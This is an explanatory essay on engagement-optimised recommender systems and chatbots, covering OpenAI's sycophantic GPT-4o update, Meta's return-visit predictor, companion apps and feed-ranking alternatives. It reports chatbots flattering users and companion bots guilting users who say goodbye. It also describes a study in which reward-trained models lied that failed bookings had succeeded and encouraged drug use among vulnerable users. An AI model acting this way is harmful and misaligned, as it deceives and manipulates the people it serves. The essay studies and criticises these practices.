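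The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it released the update.

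*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested a handful. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users excessively. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that the team had set up an internal messaging channel to discuss it. If they are right, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests.

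OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users posted examples of absurd flattery. In one that Fortune described, ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

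The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the flattery because it measured the model partly by the kind of approval that had helped to train it. Schultzberg's enlarged like button had the same problem.

The test may also have been too short. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy a compliment at first but find it grating after many repetitions. However, the complaints don't prove that most users disliked HH, since people who post about a chatbot may not be typical of its users.

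### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also somewhat sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima also reported that the restored model remained sycophantic.

OpenAI had been training on users' approval for some time. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces another Journal report on a method staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the ones people preferred. Early versions with a lot of this training were not much better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's own tests, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public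 website where visitors compare answers from two models. One person who worked on the model called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the method, although some staff had warned that relying on it too heavily could make the model unsafe.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable. Some users said they felt they had lost a friend, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users' attachment can therefore make a change hard to undo, even when the company considers it a mistake. OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that 100,000 people were still using it every day.

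OpenAI also kept its engagement targets. In October 2025 a memo to staff set a goal to raise daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In another memo that December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. The company says it balances user feedback with expert review and safety testing, and that it has changed its training so that feedback doesn't carry too much weight.

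How much harm the flattery did is much less clear. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so some would have had such a crisis anyway, and the cases have no comparison group. HH was in use for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of the cases.

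### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Researchers can study this risk more safely with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, and repeatedly trained it based on which conversations earned approval.

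In one setting, the simulated users wanted help booking something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

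Not all real users would reward that kind of encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it. They described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could still pick out the vulnerable users when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

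Such a model could easily pass an A/B test. If it raises approval from 50 to 90 per cent among the vulnerable 2 per cent of users and leaves everyone else's unchanged, average approval rises by 0.8 percentage points. The average doesn't show which users the gain came from.

The harm would be much harder to detect. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the usual sample-size formula, a company would need about 2.3 million users in each group of an experiment to detect a 10 per cent relative increase in that share. It would also have to look for such signs, which OpenAI was not yet doing in spring 2025.

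Williams and colleagues tested two obvious remedies, which worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped lying about its success and more often steered users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

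The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers wrote the rules that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The finding about the 2 per cent is the most worrying, because it could apply even if only a few real users reward harmful answers.

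### Choosing versions by predicted return visits

A company can also optimise for engagement before any user sees a new version. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, describes how. Meta's live tests took seven days each, and there were too few slots for all the versions that teams wanted to compare.

The researchers first trained a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, on records of real conversations. It predicted whether someone would start a new session within six hours of finishing the last one. To score a new version of the chatbot, they had it write the next reply in each of 4,832 unfinished conversations. The classifier estimated how likely each reply was to bring the person back, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the current version's.

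A formula then used the difference to predict how engagement would change in a seven-day live test. It combined the classifier's score with three other features, including whether the new version was in a higher or lower capability tier than the current one.

The researchers fixed the formula and checked its predictions against eight later experiments, which contained 113 comparisons between versions.

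| | Classifier alone | Full formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear predictions | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| No clear change in the live test | 17 | 17 |

The classifier's 31 worst mistakes all came from comparisons between models in different tiers. In those comparisons, a measure of whether people return within six hours predicted the wrong direction even for Meta's own weekly engagement measure, until the formula corrected it. Among models in the same tier, the formula got 25 of 42 clear predictions right and the classifier alone got 23 of 40, so the formula may have added nothing there. Meta mainly uses the method to compare models in the same tier, to choose which stages of a model's training and which sets of standing instructions to test live.

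Li and colleagues warn that their target does not measure users' welfare. Someone who asks how to remove a wine stain and returns two hours later may have a new question, or may be back because the stain has got worse. The six-hour measure counts both returns as successes. Li and colleagues add that optimising for this measure could reward needlessly long interactions, and that people should not use the prediction to decide what to launch.

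The prediction could still affect what gets launched. If a company has 100 candidate versions and can test only ten, even a launch rule based on welfare can choose only among those ten. A version that solved people's problems so well that they needed it less might never reach a live test. The researchers accept that their method could discard versions that would have helped users, and they can't say how often this happens.

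### Companion apps and the goodbye

Some apps sell companionship through chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. Users often say goodbye before leaving, which gives the chatbot a chance to respond. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps responded. They held 200 short conversations with each app, using a language model to write the user's side, and ended each conversation with a farewell.

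They classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the farewell or hinted at something the user would miss. The share was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. (The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish. With it, the average is 31 per cent.)

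The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which everyone was free to leave. The chatbot's reply to the farewell varied at random:

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
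| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People stayed mainly out of curiosity or to object, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of those who sent at least one more message, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave. This is unusually direct evidence that a design can raise engagement against users' wishes, because the users had just stated those wishes.

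The tactics that added the extra minute might later drive users away. In a final experiment, they made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. A short A/B test would record the longer conversations but could end before users left.

The audit does not show that any company tested these replies or trained its models to produce them. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been written to be clingy. Language models could also have learned pleading farewells from fiction. To trace the replies to optimisation, researchers would need the companies' test records, or copies of a model from before and after it was trained for engagement.

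### Loneliness and relationships

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to it more. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research, including their own, finding that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness. Both results could be right if a short daily chat helps but hours of use replace time with other people.

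Neither result isolates the effect of optimising for engagement, because neither study compared a chatbot trained for engagement with one trained for something else. The studies also don't show whether people with an AI companion become less likely to look for a human partner. To find out, researchers would have to follow users for much longer than a month and record whom they dated as well as how lonely they felt.

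## Changing the objective and checking the result

Meta's researchers trained their chatbot classifier to predict whether people would return within six hours. They could instead have trained it to predict whether people would say a reply had solved their problem, but they would first have had to ask some of them. A company that wants a better objective than engagement usually has to start by asking its users questions. Few users answer, and the most important answers can take years to get.

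### Surveys that feed the ranking

The easiest change is to ask a sample of users about a post they have just seen, for example whether it was worth their time. Engineers then train a model to predict how any user would answer the question about any post, and add that prediction to the ranking score with its own weight. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, using predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent.

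The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If a feed used such predictions to pick the post with the highest predicted rating out of 200, and both predictions and answers followed a bell curve, the chosen post would rate about 0.55 standard deviations above the average post. With perfect predictions, it would rate 2.7 standard deviations above. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues that questionnaires capture satisfaction more accurately than behaviour does, but there are far fewer answers than clicks to learn from.

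The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Staff at the workshop said that people rarely give anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. To spread the answers out, YouTube has used a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with most of the options positive. A company can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

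### When only 2 per cent answer

Suppose 60 per cent of a platform's users are satisfied with it. Satisfied users answer a survey 3 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users 0.5 per cent, so 2 per cent answer overall. The company then tests a new version that satisfies only 50 per cent. For every 100,000 users it surveys, it gets:

| | Truly satisfied | Satisfied answers | Dissatisfied answers | Measured satisfaction |
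| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 60% | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| New version, same response rates | 50% | 1,500 | 250 | 86% |
| New version, if only 0.2% of dissatisfied users answer | 50% | 1,500 | 100 | 94% |

If response rates stay the same, the old version still scores higher in the survey, but a loss of 10 points appears as a loss of 4. If the new version irritates people so much that they stop answering surveys, the company will launch the worse version because it appears to satisfy people more. Surveying more people wouldn't help, because both kinds of answer would increase in the same proportion.

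One correction is to weight each answer by 1 divided by that person's chance of answering. For the old version, each satisfied answer would count as 33 people and each dissatisfied one as 200, which brings the estimate back to 60 per cent. *USM* (2024) describes a video recommender that does this, using a second model to predict who will submit a survey. But such a model can use only the data the company records about users, such as how much they watch. If satisfied and dissatisfied users look the same in those data, every answer gets a weight of 50 and the estimate stays at 90 per cent. A falling response rate is still a warning sign, and in the last row of the table it drops from 2 to 1.6 per cent.

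Shorter surveys may not solve the problem either. The team behind POPROX, a news recommender built for research, kept its weekly surveys as short as possible, but participation was still very low, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025).

### Stated preferences and controls

A platform can also let people say directly what they want to see, with buttons such as "see less like this". The European Commission has suggested that TikTok rely more on these stated preferences. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the "X" that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

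On most platforms, at most a few per cent of users use these controls, so the default setting often determines the result. Only 0.72 per cent of people hid their like counts when Meta left the choice to them, but 35 per cent kept the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default.

Some people use controls to harm others, for example by organising supporters to report an opponent's posts. Platforms respond by limiting how much such signals count, or by giving less weight to users who misuse them. Even honest preferences can have unwanted effects. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted feeds by users' stated preferences, the feeds showed fewer tweets from political opponents.

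### Approval across groups

"Bridging" algorithms try to avoid that problem by favouring posts that people on different sides approve of. Suppose 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans like one post, while 40 per cent of each like another. If the parties are equal in size, ranking by average approval puts the first post higher, at 45 per cent to 40. Ranking by approval in whichever party likes the post less puts the second higher, at 40 per cent to 10.

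X's Community Notes system uses a similar idea to decide which notes to attach to misleading posts. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments liked by a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those liked by one side. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which a bridging algorithm increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases.

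A rule that requires approval from both sides would rank a true and important post low if it pleased only one of them, and might promote something bland instead. Campaigners could also set up accounts that pose as members of the other party.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested bridging and other alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit without the platforms' help. Participants installed a Chrome extension on their computers. When they opened one of the sites, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged and with the same delay, so that slower loading would not distort the comparison.

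The researchers analysed data from 9,386 American adults who kept the extension for at least a week. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election. A panel of experts chose three of the five algorithms through a competition. The researchers chose the other two, which used software from Google's Jigsaw unit, one of the project's funders.

The table gives each algorithm's effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations, and on minutes a day spent on each site. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

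| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Facebook | X | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, threats and outrage down | **−0.042** | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
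| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | **−0.044** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 49th percentile. The Meta trials of 2020 could not distinguish effects this small from zero, so the two sets of results may not conflict. The researchers also report that the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one, about 40 points on a 100-point scale, shrank by 1.5 points. They compare this with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarisation, but the change is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on its own.

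Social trust rose slightly. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. People's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. Most of this decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

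The evidence for worse experiences is statistically stronger than the evidence for a fall in polarisation. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005. The published estimates imply p-values of about 0.02 for polarisation and 0.002 for experiences.

For the five algorithms together, Stray and colleagues report that daily time fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7 per cent) on Facebook and 0.20 minutes (about 11 per cent) on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11 per cent) on X. These figures may be wrong, because they are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two Uprank Bridging algorithms alone. Averaging the five separate effects, weighted by the number of people, gives falls of about 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.11 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible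 to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls the paper an initial one, so a later version may settle this.

On either set of figures, the claim that polarisation can fall without a loss of engagement holds much better for X than for Facebook. A company that launches changes for gains of 0.1 per cent would not willingly give up 5 to 7 per cent. The rise on X suggests that X's ranking was not even very good at maximising use. But the extension worked only on computers, so none of these figures includes time on phones.

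Stray and colleagues expect that the effect would be larger if a platform used such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and other creators would then have a reason to post differently. This is plausible, but their trial could not test it.

### Feeds that users write themselves

Another approach is to let each person describe the feed they want. El Malki and colleagues built Bonsai to do this on Bluesky. A user might ask for thoughtful posts by climate scientists and no arguments about elections. A language model turns the request into a list of sources and rules, which the user can edit. Bonsai then collects posts, scores how well they match the request and orders them by the user's chosen balance of relevance, recency and popularity.

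Fifteen people tried Bonsai in a study lasting several weeks. They found new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some found it a strain. People who volunteer for such a study are probably unusually willing to make that effort. If most users left the default feed alone, as they do with other controls, Bonsai would help only a few of them. Creators would also have a reason to write posts that exploit the language model's mistakes.

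### Limits on use

Limiting how long or how easily people can use an app doesn't require a better ranking. OneSec makes people wait before an app opens. People set up MyTime to restrict apps they considered a poor use of their time. According to El Malki and colleagues, it cut use of those apps by 21 per cent without reducing use of the apps people valued. The daily limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment also reduced use.

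However, a person who cuts an hour of scrolling to 45 minutes may still see the same distressing videos, and the company can keep optimising the time that remains. People can also override a limit or switch to another app. A hard cap that covers all children, like the one Meta agreed to in its settlement with the American states, limits a teenager's friends too, so the teenager may miss less by putting the phone down than if they had set a limit alone.

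### Checking with a long holdout

Whichever remedy a company chooses, it can withhold the change from some users (a holdout) and survey both groups about their lives. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably tiny. But people in the holdout still saw posts from publishers who were responding to the new formula.

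Narrow survey questions are more likely than broad ones to show a change. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 per cent, but general well-being did not change detectably. Some platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that effects often differ by country, age and how much people use the product. An average change of 1 per cent could be a change of 10 per cent for a tenth of users and none for the rest, so a company should decide in advance which groups to examine.

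The survey also has to reach people who have left. If a change drives away the unhappiest tenth of users, average satisfaction will rise among those who remain.

### What a dating app would have to ask

To optimise for lasting couples, a dating app would need to know whether people were in a happy relationship a year or more after joining, including those who had deleted the app or met a partner elsewhere. If it counted only couples who met on the app, it could score well by replacing relationships that would have started offline.

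Hinge's first-date survey, "We Met", is a step in this direction. Hinge's *What is We Met* explains that if someone doesn't want a second date, the company considers this when it recommends new people to them.

Engadget (2018) reported Hinge's claim that 90 per cent of members in early tests said their first dates were great and 72 per cent wanted a second. If two people's answers were unrelated, both would want a second date about half the time (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The real share could be lower, because not everyone answers. According to Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature Is Designed To Make Your Next First Date Even Better*, the survey appeared four days after people swapped numbers, to those who opened the app, so it might miss people who had already fallen in love or given up on dating.

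Hinge could reach some of these people, since its *You might get a survey from us* says it also surveys people who aren't currently using the app. But if it waited a year for answers, it would have launched many more changes in the meantime. It could use second dates as an early signal, after checking how well they had predicted relationships among past users. If it then ranked people by that signal, though, it might favour those who are charming on a first date but don't want a lasting relationship.

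Users and staff could also game the answers. If an app showed people less often after bad reports from their dates, someone they had turned down could give a bad report in revenge. Staff could improve the app's results by asking four days after a date instead of four months.

Hinge's owner, Match Group, emphasises other numbers to investors. In its *1Q 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), it calls "Sparks" and "Sparks Coverage" Tinder's most important leading indicators. Sparks counts users who have "six-way conversations", which seems to mean at least six messages back and forth. In its *2Q 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), the company says its ultimate goal for Tinder is to grow monthly users again. A conversation is closer to a relationship than a swipe is, but the number of monthly users falls when two people pair off and leave the app.

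### What outsiders can check

Outsiders could learn most from the companies' own tests if they could see all of them. A company that chooses which tests to release can leave out the embarrassing ones, so researchers would need a complete list with each test's measures and planned length. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request some internal data, but that data won't show effects on sleep or relationships if the company never measured them.

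Researchers can also work with a company on a new experiment. Stray and Hadfield described a project with Meta in which people who agreed to take part received a Facebook feed that responded to their feedback over several months. Such projects can cover phone use, but they depend on the company's cooperation. The dispute over Meta's emergency measures in 2020 shows how control of the baseline can cause problems.

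Independent experiments avoid that dependence. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes one that changed the feeds of 1,256 Americans on X. But large experiments are expensive. Stray and colleagues screened about 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, or at least $43 for each person in the final sample. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. A platform could also break an experiment's browser extension by changing its website.

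A regulator could require large platforms to withhold each year's launches from a random group of users and report the results. The rule would have to specify which outcomes to measure, ideally with the same survey questions for every platform, and an independent body should run the surveys. Otherwise a company could choose flattering questions or leave its most harmful features out of the test. It could even let the old version become slow and faulty, which would make the new one look better. To measure effects on couples and births, the regulator would need to have launches withheld from whole communities.

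### The companies' objections

Companies can reasonably object that these checks threaten privacy. Someone has to link records of an app's use to intimate facts about people's lives to learn whether it affects relationships or births. A dating app would also have to keep contact details for people who had deleted their accounts and expected those details to be deleted too. An independent body could ask for consent, hold the linked records itself and publish only averages. This would reduce the risk but not remove it.

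Such a rule would also burden companies. In the earlier example, 200 launches raised use by 22 per cent. Withholding them from 1 per cent of users would reduce total use by about 0.2 per cent, which is more than a typical launch adds, and the company's engineers would have to maintain the old version. Surveys would add to the burden, because detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 18,000 answers per group. If 2 per cent of people respond, the company has to ask about 890,000 people in each group. Facebook could do that easily, but a small dating app could not, which is a good reason to apply the rule only to the largest platforms.

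Companies also worry that if they had to publish their tests, rivals would copy the successful changes. A regulator could address most of this concern by publishing only the combined effect of a year's launches, after a delay. A harder objection to answer is that a company that gives up engagement while its competitors do not will lose users to them, as the 2020 trials suggest. This is a reason for companies not to act alone, but it also supports rules that bind them all.
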